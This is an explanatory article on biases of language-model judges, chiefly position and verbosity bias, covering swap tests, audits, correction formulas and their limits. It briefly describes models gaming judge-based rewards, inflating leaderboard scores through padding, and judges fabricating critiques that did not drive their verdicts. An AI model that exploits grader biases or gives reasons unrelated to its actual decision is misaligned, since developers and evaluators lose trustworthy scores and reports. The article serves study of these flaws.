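# Biases of language-model judges found by testing their behavior

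## What a model judge is and how it is tested from outside

A model judge is a large language model that grades the output of other language models. It receives a question, one or more answers and usually some instructions about what counts as good, and it returns a score or a choice. Developers turned to judges because older automatic measures mostly counted the words an answer shared with a reference text, which works badly for open-ended questions, and because paying people to read everything is slow and expensive. However, judges are known to favor some answers for reasons unrelated to quality, and their verdicts can change with the order of the answers, their length, their authorship or even a label attached to them. Most of the evidence for this comes from changing a judge's input and observing its output, which explains little about what happens inside the model.

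### Kinds of judge

In pairwise judging, the judge sees two answers to one question and says which is better. *Outcome Accuracy is Not Enough* (Wang, Liu and colleagues, 2026) gives an example in which a user asks for advertisements for something called Tips, with a limit of 100. Answer A is lively but never names the product, and by the human experts' count it runs over 100 characters. Answer B names the product and stays under the limit. The experts preferred B, and a judge has to choose between the same two answers.

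In pointwise scoring, the judge sees one answer and gives it a score. *DEEPRUBRIC* (2026), a paper on training AI systems that write research reports, has a judge read the question, the report and one criterion, such as a fact that the report should contain. The judge returns a whole number from 0 to 4, and the software divides it by 4.

A reward model is trained on preferences to score answers, and developers use its scores to train other models. Each training example has a prompt *x*, two answers *y₁* and *y₂*, and a label for the preferred answer. The standard method gives each answer a score *r* and fits the scores so that the probability of a person preferring *y₁* equals σ(*r*(*x*, *y₁*) − *r*(*x*, *y₂*)), where σ is the logistic function. An answer that scores one point higher than the other therefore has a predicted 73% chance of being preferred. *Interpreting Black Box Reward Models*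 (Sodhi, Li and colleagues, 2026) describes a reward model that OpenAI trained on people's comparisons of web pages. Given two pages with the same content, it gave the one with the stronger layout a higher score, even though that page had broken buttons.

That reward model learned from its data to put layout before working buttons, and nobody wrote that preference down as a criterion. A judge that works from a rubric (a written list of criteria) has criteria people can read, though the rubric only records what the judge was supposed to do. The two kinds have started to merge, and some laboratories now call a judge that writes out its reasoning a "generative reward model".

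### Uses in 2026

Model judges are used most visibly in benchmarks such as AlpacaEval, Arena-Hard and WildBench, which all score models by a judge's verdicts. Norman, Rivera and Hughes (2026), in *Reliability without Validity*, also point to hundreds of documented deployments in industry, including one at the delivery company DoorDash to evaluate its search results.

Judges also produce preference data. *From Generation to Judgment* (Li, Jiang and colleagues, 2024), a survey of the field, describes developers who have a model label answers for helpfulness because human labels cost too much. Those labels can then shape other judges. In *Reinforcement Learning with Robust Rubric Rewards* (2026), several frontier models score each sampled answer, and a smaller judge learns from the median score on each criterion. Taking the median removes an error made by one model, but not a bias that most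 of the models share.

A biased judge can do the most damage in training, because the model being trained learns to produce whatever scores well. *DeepSeek-V4* (2026), the technical report on the Chinese laboratory's current model family, describes using programs to check answers where possible, as with much code and mathematics. For everything else, DeepSeek has dropped the conventional reward model, which outputs a bare score. Instead, the same network that writes the answers grades them against rubrics, and reinforcement learning (training by reward) improves its writing and grading together. DeepSeek calls the resulting scores "highly robust", though this is the laboratory's assessment of its own judge. OpenAI also uses language models in training to read transcripts and produce scores that feed into the reward, according to *A review of “Investigating the consequences of accidentally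 grading CoT during RL”* by Redwood Research, an AI safety organization.

A small laboratory can do all of this. *Autorubric* (2026) used the scores of Google's Gemini 3 Flash directly as the reward over 50 training steps, and the judging cost about $12. In *Small Language Models as Judges for Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2026), training against a judge with only 8 billion parameters raised a model's rubric score on science questions from 0.232 to 0.594.

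Safety grading is the remaining large use. Li and colleagues found that developers either give a general-purpose model a written policy and ask whether an answer breaks it, or train a small model on examples of harmful content.

### Why agreement with people is not enough

The usual check on a judge is to compare its verdicts with human ones, but high agreement doesn't show how the judge reached its verdicts. Suppose that in a set of answer pairs, the longer answer is also the better one 80% of the time. A judge that only counted words would agree with people on 80% of the pairs, and so might a judge that read every answer carefully and made ordinary mistakes. *Measuring Reward-Seeking by Instilling Contrastive Beliefs* (Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues, 2026) describes a well-known example of the same problem outside judging, in which an agent was rewarded for collecting a coin that always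 lay at the right-hand end of the level and learned to run right.

The Tips advertisements show what this may look like in a judge. Wang and colleagues gave the pair to two OpenAI models, o3 and o3-mini, and both chose B, as the experts had. The experts gave four reasons for their verdict. Three of these, including the missing product name and the broken limit, were also among o3's reasons, but none were among o3-mini's. Instead, o3-mini praised B for its emoji, its clear labels and a heading that gave the advertisements' length as under 100 characters, without checking whether that was true.

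To see how common this is, Wang and colleagues took human verdicts with written reasons from a dataset called HelpSteer3, split the reasons into separate points, and had another model count how many of those points each of 19 judge models recovered. Each judge reason could match at most one human reason, so a single vague remark could not count as several. The best judge recovered only about 40% of the human points, and o3-mini scored almost 50% lower than o3 despite similar accuracy on the verdicts. *Reward Modeling from Natural Language Human Feedback* (2026) reports rates of correct verdicts with flawed critiques of 26.10% for Gemini 2.5 Pro and 33.62% for Claude 3.7 Sonnet. The same mismatch hardly ever occurred in mathematics, probably because, as the paper argues, it is hard to reach the correct number by bad reasoning, whereas a guess between two answers is right half the time.

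Both studies are limited because they compare the reasons that a judge writes down, and a model can write a reason that played no part in its verdict. *RubricBench* (2026) warns that judges often fabricate critiques to justify a biased decision. So the o3-mini example gives reason to suspect that the heading affected the verdict, but doesn't prove it.

Correcting for luck helps with a different problem. Cohen's kappa is a measure of agreement beyond chance:

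κ = (*pₒ* − *pₑ*) / (1 − *pₑ*)

Here *pₒ* is the observed agreement and *pₑ* is the agreement expected by chance. Norman and colleagues ran 21 judges on MT-Bench, a benchmark with 2,391 expert comparisons, and report that 85% agreement there corresponds to a kappa of about 0.48. Chance explains only part of that drop, since 85% agreement would give a kappa of about 0.78 if chance agreement were one third, the figure they use. The rest probably comes from ties, because their percentage excludes pairs that the experts called a tie and their kappa apparently includes them. Kappa corrects only for chance agreement, so a judge that just counts words will still have a kappa above zero wherever longer answers tend to be better.

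Repeating the test does not help much either, because a judge that always picks the first answer will give the same verdict every time.

### Bias as a broken invariance

What separates the word counter from the careful reader is how each responds when length changes and quality does not. Xu, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Inside the Unfair Judge*, turn this idea into a definition. Let *x* be the judge's input, meaning the question and the answer set into a prompt, and let *s*(*x*) be the score, in their case from 1 to 10. Let *T* be a change that leaves the facts and the logic of the answer alone. A fair judge then satisfies

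E[*s*(*T*(*x*))] = E[*s*(*x*)]

where E stands for the average. Any systematic difference between the two sides is the bias. The average is there because a judge may give the same input a 6 on one run and a 7 on the next, and a single changed score therefore means little.

The definition also applies to pairwise judging. If *T* swaps the order of the two answers, the probability that a given answer wins should stay the same. If it changes, the judge has a position bias.

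The equation can miss a bias because it averages over a whole dataset. If a cue raises half of the scores by a point and lowers the other half by a point, the mean stays the same. The equation also doesn't test whether the judge is competent, since a useless judge that gave every answer a 5 would satisfy it for every possible *T*. A reliable judge has to agree with people as well as give the same scores after harmless changes.

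### The three parts of a behavioral test

A behavioral test, also called a black-box test, uses only the judge's inputs and outputs. It needs a suspected cue, a change that alters the cue without affecting the answer's quality, and a comparison condition. For example, the heading over answer B read "Tips Ads (Under 100 Characters)", and the suspected cue is the claim in brackets. A tester would delete that claim, leave the advertisements as they were, and use the original pair as the comparison condition. The tester would run both versions over many similar pairs and count how often B stops winning.

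Testing from outside fails most basically when nobody suspects the cue. Xu and colleagues tested seven kinds of cue, including claimed authorship, length, the opinion of earlier reviewers and inserted citations. They took all seven from earlier work on judges, which makes their results comparable with other people's but means they would miss any eighth cue. Sodhi and colleagues concede that reward models "can learn behaviors we do not fully understand", and it is hard to test for a behavior no one has thought of.

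The change can also alter quality. Suppose the tester had added the bracketed claim to answer A instead of deleting it from answer B. Answer A breaks the limit, so the claim would be false, and a judge would be right to mark the answer down. Xu and colleagues avoid this problem for four of their seven cues by attaching a note and leaving the answer unchanged. For the other three, a language model edits the text. People checked that the rewrites for length and tone preserved quality, but that check did not cover the third kind of edit, which inserts a plausible academic-looking citation. This edit may well add a reference that does not support the text or does not exist, and many careful readers would count that as a fault.

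Finally, the comparison may have a confound, a second difference between the two conditions that could explain the result. Deleting B's whole heading would remove the formatting and one mention of the product's name along with the claim about length, and the tester could not tell which of these mattered. Some published test sets also have confounds. Norman and colleagues note that RewardBench, a widely used collection for evaluating judges, put the correct answer in place A every time. On such a set, a judge that always answers "A" scores 100%, and any judge that makes at least one mistake has a kappa of zero. This is because when every human label is A, observed agreement and chance agreement both equal the share of pairs on which the judge answers "A". When Norman and colleagues shuffled the order pair by pair, kappa ranged from 0.616 to 0.898.

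### Inspection

Inspection, or white-box analysis, means studying the judge's weights or its internal activations. A language model processes text in layers. For every piece of the text, each layer produces a long list of numbers, called activations, which the next layer takes as its input. The model computes its verdict from these activations, so any effect a cue has on the verdict must pass through them.

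A behavioral test can show whether a cue changes the score and by how much. Inspection means looking inside the model for the changes that lead from the cue to the score. The judge's written explanation is another output, so reading it is not inspection, even if it seems to describe the judge's reasoning.

Studying a judge's activations requires access to its weights, which behavioral tests do not need. Xu and colleagues ran their behavioral tests on seven judges, including OpenAI's GPT-4.1, which outsiders can only query. They studied activations in three, all with openly available weights and none larger than 14 billion parameters. This method can also miss biases triggered by cues that researchers don't suspect, since Xu and colleagues found the internal traces of bias by comparing answers with and without the same seven cues.

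## Swapping the order of two answers

The simplest behavioral test of a pairwise judge is to ask it the same question twice, swapping the order of the two answers the second time. If the judge picks whichever answer comes first both times, its verdict depended on the order.

Swapping the order of two answers is a clean way to test a judge because the question and both answers stay the same, word for word. The swap therefore cannot make either answer better or worse, as inserting a citation might. A fair judge picks the same winner in both orders, so the tester doesn't need human labels or a known correct answer, and the test works on essays and advice as well as on mathematics. Verdicts also vary between identical runs, so a careful tester repeats each order a few times to see how much of the change is due to chance.

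### The first measurements

Wang, Li and colleagues (2023), in *Large Language Models are not Fair Evaluators*, had ChatGPT compare its own answers to 80 questions with those of Vicuna-13B, a small open model. They could make Vicuna-13B win on 66 of the 80 questions just by choosing the order of the answers. They also had people label each pair as a win, tie or loss, and reported that correcting for order brought ChatGPT's judgments closer to the human ones.

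A month later, Zheng, Chiang and colleagues (2023) ran the swap test in *Judging LLM-as-a-Judge with MT-Bench and Chatbot Arena*, the paper that introduced MT-Bench. They called a judge consistent on a pair if it gave the same result in both orders. GPT-4 was consistent on 65.0% of pairs, so its verdict on more than a third of them depended on the order or on luck. Putting three examples of good judgments in the prompt raised its consistency to 77.5%. However, Zheng and colleagues pointed out that a more consistent judge isn't necessarily more accurate, and that the examples might introduce new biases.

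Judges differed in which position they favored. According to *A Survey on LLM-as-a-Judge* (2024), GPT-4 tended to favor the first answer and ChatGPT the second. A developer who always put their own model's answer second would have helped it when ChatGPT was the judge but hurt it when GPT-4 was.

### Flips and direction

The flip rate is the share of pairs on which the verdict changes after a swap. The other common measure looks at all the presentations together and asks how far first place's share of wins is from one half:

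position bias = |P(A wins) − 0.5|

where A is whichever answer comes first. These two numbers can come apart completely.

Suppose a judge sees 100 pairs of answers in both orders, never calls a tie, and flips on 30 of the pairs. On each of the other 70, the same answer wins once from first place and once from second, so first place gets 70 wins. If the judge chooses the first answer both times on 25 of the flipped pairs and the second answer both times on the other 5, first place gets another 50 wins. It therefore wins 120 of 200 presentations, or 60%, and the bias is 0.10. If the flips split 15 and 15 instead, first place wins 70 + 30 = 100 of 200, and the measured bias is zero even though the judge still flips on 30% of the pairs.

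A zero of this kind could mean that the judge is guessing on the 30 pairs, or that it favors the first answer on some kinds of question and the second on others. *The Coin Flip Judge?* (2026) reports what looks like the second case. OpenAI's GPT-4.1-mini chose the first answer in most of its verdicts on 17 of 29 questions, which is compatible with an even split, but 24 of the 29 questions individually showed a significant lean toward one position. An answer can also win repeatedly because it is better, so a result like this is convincing only if the judge saw each pair in both orders.

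Shi, Ma and colleagues (2025), in *Judging the Judges*, used three separate measures:

- Repetition stability is how often a judge gives the same verdict when it sees the same prompt again, with the order unchanged.
- Position consistency is how often the same answer wins after a swap, which is one minus the flip rate.
- Preference fairness is how far the judge leans toward one place.

In the example above, both versions of the judge have a position consistency of 70%, but only the version with the 25–5 split is unfair. Repetition stability would show whether the version with the 15–15 split is guessing. Shi and colleagues applied these measures to 15 judges on 22 tasks, with answers from about 40 models, in more than 150,000 evaluations. They concluded that position bias is not due to chance and that it varies a lot between judges and tasks.

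A high enough flip rate can rule out pure guessing without any repeated runs. *Are We on the Right Way to Assessing LLM-as-a-Judge?* (2025) swapped the order of the answers in 1,120 pairs and found inconsistent verdicts on 25.3% of them for Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite, 44.4% for a Qwen model with 4 billion parameters, and 76.2% for Llama 3 8B. A judge that chose at random among first, second and tie would be inconsistent on about 67% of pairs. Llama was inconsistent more often than that, so it must have been favoring one position.

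### An audit of 21 judges in 2026

Most of these judges are now old or small. Norman and colleagues ran a much larger audit in March and April 2026, with 21 judges from nine providers and about 541,000 judgments. Besides MT-Bench and RewardBench, they used JudgeBench, a set of 350 items with objectively correct answers. For 17 of the judges, they ran every MT-Bench and JudgeBench pair in both orders, three to five times. From these runs they calculated a flip rate and a test-retest reliability (agreement between repeated runs, where 1 is perfect). They measured position bias for all 21 judges, but only on MT-Bench. Every judge used the same prompt template and a temperature of 0, which removes most of the randomness from a model's output.

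The table gives ten of the judges. Gemini 2.5 Pro was not among the 17 with repeated runs.

| Judge | Position bias, MT-Bench | Flip rate, MT-Bench | Flip rate, JudgeBench | Test-retest reliability, MT-Bench |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 0.002 | – | – | – |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 0.004 | 0.038 | 0.022 | 0.958 |
| GPT-5.4-mini | 0.013 | 0.137 | 0.196 | 0.889 |
| MiniMax M2.7 | 0.020 | 0.181 | 0.156 | 0.888 |
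| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 0.041 | 0.123 | 0.164 | 0.935 |
| GPT-4o-mini | 0.047 | 0.127 | 0.380 | 0.959 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 0.057 | 0.077 | 0.253 | 0.954 |
| GPT-5.4 | 0.083 | 0.114 | 0.105 | 0.932 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 0.125 | 0.122 | 0.219 | 0.988 |
| Qwen 3 8B | 0.192 | 0.189 | 0.367 | 0.992 |

Position bias ranged from 0.002 for Gemini 2.5 Pro to 0.192 for Qwen 3 8B. GPT-5.4 had the fourth-highest bias of the 21 judges, even though it came out in the month the audit began. Two judges, Qwen 3 8B and Gemini 2.5 Flash, had both a test-retest reliability above 0.95 and a position bias above 0.10. Norman and colleagues call this a paradox, but a consistent bias will repeat from run to run. They recommend checking that a judge with reliability above 0.95 also has a bias below 0.10 before trusting it.

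MiniMax M2.7 and Qwen 3 8B flipped about equally often on MT-Bench, but their biases differed by a factor of almost ten. MiniMax also had the lowest reliability of the 17 judges, so many of its flips were probably noise that went in both directions, roughly like the 15–15 split in the example.

The bias figures don't fit the flip rates. Without ties, a judge's bias can be at most half its flip rate, and it reaches that limit only when every flip favors the same place. Yet 9 of the 17 judges exceed this limit, and Qwen's bias is higher than its flip rate. Norman and colleagues probably counted a tie as a presentation that first place did not win. If so, a judge that favored neither place but called a tie 20% of the time would show first place winning 40% of the time, for a bias of 0.10. Ties could also hide a real preference for first place by lowering its share of wins to one half. The flip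 rate is therefore probably safer for comparing two judges.

In their audit, Norman and colleagues report that small and cheap judges have the most position bias, and they point to the gap between Gemini 2.5 Pro and Gemini 2.5 Flash. To keep the judges comparable, they suppressed the reasoning that newer models write out before answering. But they allowed Gemini 2.5 Pro 128 tokens (pieces of words) of reasoning and Flash none, so the gap could come from reasoning instead of size. They had also predicted that three reasoning models would stay below 0.05. Only Gemini 3.1 Pro did. It had the same 128-token allowance, while GPT-5.4 and DeepSeek V3.2 had their reasoning switched off. These results suggest that a little reasoning might reduce position bias, but *Improving LLM-as-a-Judge Inference with the Judgment Distribution* (2025) found that extreme cases of position bias in pairwise judging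 became rarer when judges skipped the reasoning.

### The same judge on another task

Claude Haiku 4.5, a small Anthropic model, had a bias of 0.041 on MT-Bench, the tenth lowest of the 21 in the audit. In *BayesJudge*, Zhang, Meng and colleagues (2026) gave the same model pairs of machine-written summaries from SummEval, a collection based on 100 news articles, and again asked in both orders at temperature 0. Its verdict changed on 908 pairs. On 794 of these it chose whichever summary came second, and on one it chose whichever came first. The other 113 were mixed cases, such as a tie in one order and a winner in the other. The main SummEval experiments used 1,000 pairs. If this test did too, the flip rate was about 91%, compared with 12% on MT-Bench.

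A third dataset also suggests that the MT-Bench figure understates the problem. In *DIAL*, Cai, Fan and colleagues (2026) tested a different set of 21 judges on Chatbot Arena, where people had compared answers from two models. The five judges with the most flips included Claude Haiku 4.5 and a DeepSeek model with only 1.5 billion parameters.

The same judge can favor the first answer in one test and the second in another. GPT-4o-mini favored the first answer on 21 of 29 questions in *The Coin Flip Judge?*. On SummEval, it chose whichever summary came second in both orders on 273 pairs, and whichever came first on 27.

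So a figure for position bias applies only to a particular judge on a particular task, and probably only to a particular prompt wording. These studies used different prompts, so the task alone may not explain the differences in their results. *First-Person Fairness in Chatbots* (2024), an OpenAI study that used a model to compare pairs of chatbot responses, found that the favored position and the strength of the preference changed with the feature in question and with the wording. Readers therefore cannot learn from a published table how Claude Haiku 4.5 will behave on their own data.

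Shi and colleagues found that position bias depends strongly on the gap in quality between the two answers and only weakly on the length of the text. Swapping the order can change the verdict when the answers are close in quality, but a clearly better answer wins in either position.

A judge's flip rate seems to depend on whether it can tell which answer is better. From MT-Bench to JudgeBench, GPT-4o-mini's flip rate tripled to 0.380, while that of Claude Opus 4.6 fell to 0.022. GPT-4o-mini picked the correct answer on JudgeBench only about 68% of the time, compared with about 96% for Opus. Order is therefore likely to matter most when two models are both strong and their answers are hard to separate, which is when people most want a judge's help.

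### Remedies and what they leave unrepaired

The usual remedy is to ask the judge in both orders and combine the results. If a developer averages them, neither model gains overall from its position, because each model's answer appears equally often in each place. The judge is still as biased as before, though, and *JudgeLM* (2023) objects that the method doubles the time without making the judge more reliable.

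A stricter version counts a win only when the same answer wins in both orders, and records a tie whenever the verdict flips. This keeps verdicts that depend on order from counting as wins, but it discards many verdicts. In the example with 100 pairs, 30 become ties, and with Claude Haiku 4.5 on SummEval, about nine in ten pairs would. These ties can also be misleading, because a tie is supposed to mean that the answers are equally good, while a flip may only mean that the judge could not tell which was better.

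*First-Person Fairness in Chatbots* used a softer form of the same idea. OpenAI's researchers recorded the probability that the judge gave to each outcome (one response is better, the other is better, or they are similar) in both orders, and kept the smaller of the two values. Suppose the judge gives 80% to whichever response comes first, 10% to the other and 10% to "similar". Averaging over the two orders gives each response 45% and "similar" 10%. Taking the smaller value gives all three 10%, which becomes one third each after rescaling, so the judge's confident preference for the first position disappears. The method requires the judge's probabilities, and Norman and colleagues note that most providers in their audit do not expose them.

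*JudgeLM* instead trains a judge on copies of the same examples with the answers and their scores swapped, to teach it to attend to the content. This avoids the second query. However, the scores came from GPT-4, which has a position bias itself. If GPT-4 gave an answer a high score because it came first, the swapped copy teaches the new judge to favor that answer when it comes second too. The new judge would then pass the swap test while repeating GPT-4's mistake in both orders.

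The statistical remedy is to estimate the effect of order and subtract it. Cai and colleagues start from the Bradley-Terry model, the same formula that developers use to fit reward models, and add one term for each judge:

log-odds that the judge picks *i* over *j* = *sᵢ* − *sⱼ* ± *b*

Here *sᵢ* and *sⱼ* are the scores of the two candidates. The sign is plus when *i* comes first and minus when it comes second, so a positive *b* means the judge favors first place. If *i* is better by 1 and *b* is 2, the log-odds are 3 when *i* comes first, and the judge picks *i* 95% of the time. When *i* comes second, the log-odds are −1, and the judge picks *i* 27% of the time. Averaging the two log-odds gives the true gap of 1, and halving their difference gives the order effect of 2. With only the first order, the log-odds of 3 could come from a large gap in quality or from a small gap with a strong bias.

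Averaging the probabilities still gives the right winner in this model, but it distorts how far apart the candidates are. In the example the average is 61%, which corresponds to log-odds of 0.45 instead of 1. If *i* were better by 2, the judge would pick it 98% of the time from first place and 50% from second, for an average of 74% and log-odds of 1.05. Both gaps come out too small, and the second is more than twice the first when it should be exactly twice, so no single set of scores fits them both.

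The order effect can be estimated without showing every pair in both orders. Suppose a judge sees X before Y, Y before Z, and Z before X. When the three log-odds are added, the differences in quality cancel, leaving 3*b*, three times the order effect. Cai and colleagues prove that, when the comparisons connect all the candidates, the order effect can be separated from quality if and only if the data contain a loop like this, in which the order effects don't cancel. A pair shown in both orders is the shortest such loop. They also tested DIAL on the five judges that flipped most, after discarding 95% of the swapped copies and adding eight artificial judges that picked the first answer 90% of the time. Methods that ignored order became much worse at predicting human preferences, while DIAL stayed stable.

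The correction assumes one constant *b* for each judge, but the bias evidently varies from task to task. When Cai and colleagues simulated an order effect that varied from pair to pair, the correlation between the estimated ranking and the true one fell from 0.972 to 0.928, still higher than when order was ignored. They also dropped ties before fitting the model, which they acknowledge may carry information about position.

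Zhang and colleagues use a similar model that keeps ties, but the model can underestimate a strong bias. In their simulation, the estimated order term for an artificial judge was 1.40, while the true value was 2.0. For Claude Haiku 4.5 on SummEval, the estimate was −2.35. In their formula, this means the odds of choosing the second of two equally good summaries over the first are about 110 to 1. A correction can't recover much from such a judge, because its verdicts contain very little information about the summaries.

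All of these remedies address order, but a judge can make the same mistake in both orders. Of the 21 judges in the audit, GPT-5.4-mini had the fifth-lowest position bias (0.013) but the lowest agreement with the human experts on the same benchmark (kappa of 0.376).

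## Making an answer longer

Verbosity bias is a tendency to favor the longer answer when the extra length adds nothing. A judge that always picked the longer answer would pass the swap test, because it would pick the same answer in either order. To detect the bias, a tester has to change the length of an answer.

Length is harder to test than order, because adding words to an answer usually adds information too. Suppose someone asks how to boil an egg. One answer gives the cooking time, and another also explains how to stop the shell from cracking. A judge may prefer the longer answer because it is more helpful.

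Hu, Song and colleagues (2024), in *Explaining Length Bias in LLM-Based Preference Evaluations*, divide a judge's preference into desirability and information mass. Desirability covers qualities that don't depend on length, such as correctness and consistency. Information mass is the amount of information in the answer, which grows with length. They argue that longer answers win mainly because they contain more information. If so, much of the apparent preference for length is a preference for content, which is a bias only if the reader didn't need that content.

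It is often unclear how much content a reader needs. In *Do Chatbot LLMs Talk Too Much?*, Borisov, Gröger and colleagues (2026) collected 304 prompts that need only a short answer, such as one asking for the capital of Australia. For each prompt, they wrote the shortest answer that was still correct, clear and sufficient, and counted how many more characters a chatbot used. They argue that without such a baseline, a measure of length mixes necessary content with padding. Their study is about chatbots, but the same applies to judges, and most open-ended questions have no agreed shortest answer.

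Testers usually start from an existing answer and pad it. In *Explicit Reasoning Makes Better Judges* (2025), a model adds sentences that are on topic but redundant, and is told not to introduce new information. *One Bias After Another* (2026) instead has a model make a solution to a mathematics problem at least two or three times longer by explaining each step and adding context. A student might well prefer the longer version, so a judge that prefers it isn't necessarily biased.

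### The repetitive list

An early test avoided this difficulty by lengthening answers only with repetition. In *Judging LLM-as-a-Judge with MT-Bench and Chatbot Arena*, Zheng and colleagues took 23 answers that contained a numbered list, had GPT-4 reword each list without adding information, and inserted the reworded list before the original. A list of five points became a list of ten, with each point made twice. A judge failed if it rated the longer answer as better than the original.

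Claude-v1 and GPT-3.5 each failed on 21 of the 23 answers (91.3%), while GPT-4 failed on two. The judges always called a tie when they saw two identical answers.

This is good evidence of a bias, because hardly any reader benefits from getting the same list twice. However, 23 answers is a small sample, and a judge that notices a repeated list may still miss subtler padding. GPT-4's wording may also have been clearer than the original, which would have given the new answers an advantage besides length.

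### Length-controlled win rates

A preference for length can also distort a whole leaderboard. AlpacaEval asks a model 805 questions and has GPT-4 Turbo compare each answer with one from a baseline model, also GPT-4 Turbo. The model's score is its win rate, the average probability that the judge prefers its answer. The designers randomized the order of the answers but didn't control for length, because the data they had analyzed showed that people also tended to prefer longer answers.

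Dubois, Galambosi and colleagues (2024) showed in *Length-Controlled AlpacaEval* how easily a developer could exploit this. They told GPT-4 Turbo to answer either in as much detail as possible or as concisely as possible while keeping all the necessary information. Its win rate against its own ordinary answers was 22.9% with the concise prompt and 64.3% with the detailed one. Just telling Anthropic's Claude 2.1 to give more detail raised its win rate from 15.7% to 24.4%.

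Their remedy was to estimate how much of a model's win rate came from length and remove it. For a given model, they fitted the judge's verdicts with the formula

log-odds that the model wins on question *x* = θ + φ · tanh(Δ / *s*) + ψ · γₓ

Here θ is the model's general advantage over the baseline. Δ is the length of the model's answer minus the length of the baseline's, and *s* is the standard deviation of that difference. φ is how strongly length affects the model's chance of winning. The last term accounts for question difficulty, where γₓ is the difficulty of the question and ψ is how much that difficulty affects this model. The function tanh levels off, so each extra paragraph counts for less than the one before.

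For example, suppose a model is exactly as good as the baseline and φ is 1. If its answer is one standard deviation longer, the length term is 0.76 and its chance of winning is 68%. At two standard deviations, the length term is 0.96 and the chance rises only to 72%. To calculate the length-controlled win rate, Dubois and colleagues set Δ to zero and average the predictions over all the questions. The result is an estimate of how often the model would beat the same baseline on the same questions if both answers were equally long. In the example, it is 50%.

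After this correction, the win rate of GPT-4 Turbo varied only from 41.9% with the concise prompt to 51.6% with the detailed one. The win rate of Claude 3 Opus, which wrote shorter answers than the baseline, rose from 29.0% to 40.4%. The rank correlation with the human ranking on Chatbot Arena also rose from 0.94 to 0.98 across 38 models, although with a p-value of 0.07 this could be chance.

However, the formula can't separate a judge's bias toward length from cases where a model's longer answers are actually better. Dubois and colleagues demonstrated this with an attack. They cut GPT-4's answers down to a few characters, except for those that were much better than the baseline's and about as long. The uncorrected win rate was 3.7%, but the length-controlled one was 25.9%, because the formula attributed the defeats to the answers' short length. A penalty on large values of φ brought this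 down to 12.2%, which is still more than three times the uncorrected figure. Even without an attack, the correction may unfairly lower a model's win rate if its longer answers are better because they contain more useful information.

Developers can still influence the corrected score by changing the length they ask for. *Following Length Constraints in Instructions* (2024) describes a version of Llama 3 8B trained to follow instructions about length. Its length-controlled win rate ranged from 23% to 29% depending on the length requested.

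### Two audits of the same judges

Norman and colleagues found almost no verbosity bias in their audit of 21 judges. For the answers in MT-Bench, they correlated the difference in length, len(A) − len(B), with the verdict, and every judge had a correlation below 0.011. They credit this measure to Dubois and colleagues, who instead used the regression above. Norman and colleagues recommend that people checking a judge stop giving verbosity bias a prominent place under standard pairwise prompts, but they warn against generalizing beyond their own prompt and measure.

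A controlled study by Soumik (2026), *Judging the Judges: A Systematic Evaluation of Bias Mitigation Strategies*, came to a very different result. (This is not the study of position bias by Shi and colleagues.) Soumik used 50 pairs of answers written by Gemini 2.5 Flash, in which the shorter answers averaged 64 words and the longer ones 178. The longer answer was supposed to add elaboration but no new facts, so a fair judge should call a tie. The score is the share of pairs on which the judge chose the longer answer minus the share on which it chose the shorter one, so it ranges from −1 (always the shorter) to +1 (always the longer).

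All five of Soumik's judges were also in the larger audit. The table shows his scores with a plain prompt and a longer prompt that asked for step-by-step reasoning and marks on a rubric. With the longer prompt, he ran every pair in both orders and recorded a tie when the verdicts differed.

| Judge | Length correlation, Norman and colleagues | Padding score, plain prompt | Padding score, longer prompt in both orders |
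|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 0.0025 | +0.40 | +0.32 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 0.0011 | +0.44 | +0.56 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 0.0009 | +0.24 | +0.36 |
| GPT-4o | 0.0031 | −0.04 | +0.28 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 0.0035 | −0.12 | +0.14 |

The studies also differ on which judges are most affected. Claude Sonnet 4 had the highest length correlation of the five judges, but with the plain prompt it favored shorter answers the most.

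Changes to the models can't easily explain this gap, although providers sometimes update hosted models without notice and Soumik ran his experiments in 2025, about a year before the larger audit. The two figures are furthest apart for Llama 3.3 70B, whose published weights stay the same. The prompts also differed, which may account for some of the gap.

### Natural pairs, scales and coding

One difference is that MT-Bench contains natural pairs, in which two models answered the same question independently. These answers differ in quality as well as length, so length should determine fewer verdicts than among padded pairs. But longer answers to open-ended questions are often more complete, and Dubois and colleagues note that length affects human judgments too. Even a fair judge would probably show a clearly positive correlation on natural pairs, so it is strange that 21 judges show almost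 none.

Although the scales differ, they would give nearly the same number on padded pairs. If one answer is always longer by the same amount and comes first half the time, and the judge never calls a tie, the correlation between length and verdict equals the share of wins for the longer answer minus the share for the shorter one. Llama's score of +0.44 would then be a correlation of 0.44, and Gemini 2.5 Pro's correlation of 0.0025 would mean that the longer answer won about 50.1% of the time. Variation in length and quality lowers correlations on natural pairs, but it is unlikely to lower them more than a hundredfold.

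The most likely explanation is how Norman and colleagues coded the verdicts when they pooled the two orders. For example, a judge that always picks the longer answer might compare answers of 300 and 100 words. When the long answer comes first, A is 200 words longer and wins. After the swap, A is 200 words shorter and B wins. The length difference and the verdict change together, so the correlation is strong.

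Now suppose the software calculates the length difference once and uses +200 for both orders. The same +200 is then paired with one win for A and one win for B. These cancel out, so the correlation is zero even though the judge only counts words.

Norman and colleagues don't say whether the length difference changes sign when the answers swap places, but their figures suggest it doesn't. With 2,391 pairs, verdicts unrelated to length would typically produce correlations of about 0.02 in either direction by chance. All 21 reported correlations are about half that size or less, and 18 are below 0.005. If the sign stayed the same, the two orders would cancel except on pairs where the verdict depended on the order. For a judge that flips on 10% of pairs, chance would then produce correlations of about √(0.1 / 2,391), or 0.006, which is much closer to what they found.

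All 21 values are also positive, probably because Norman and colleagues dropped the signs. If so, their table would hide any preference for shorter answers.

This inference from the published numbers could be wrong. Norman and colleagues plan to release every verdict along with the order of the answers, which would let others recalculate the correlations. For now, their result is weak evidence that verbosity bias has declined. A simple check would be to run the analysis on an artificial judge that always picks the longer answer. If that judge also scores near zero, the real judges' low scores don't show that they lack the bias.

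Soumik avoids the cancellation by coding each verdict according to which answer had more tokens, regardless of position. An earlier version of his analysis confused position with length, and the revised paper still includes its claim that all five judges preferred concise answers, which the corrected scores contradict.

His test has another weakness. The plain prompt showed each pair in only one order, and the longer answer came first in 34 of the 50 pairs. A judge that always chose the first answer would score (34 − 16) / 50 = +0.36, almost as high as Gemini 2.5 Pro. But order probably isn't the main cause, because Soumik found very little position bias when he showed the judges identical answers, and both Gemini 2.5 Pro and Llama still clearly favored longer answers when he used both orders.

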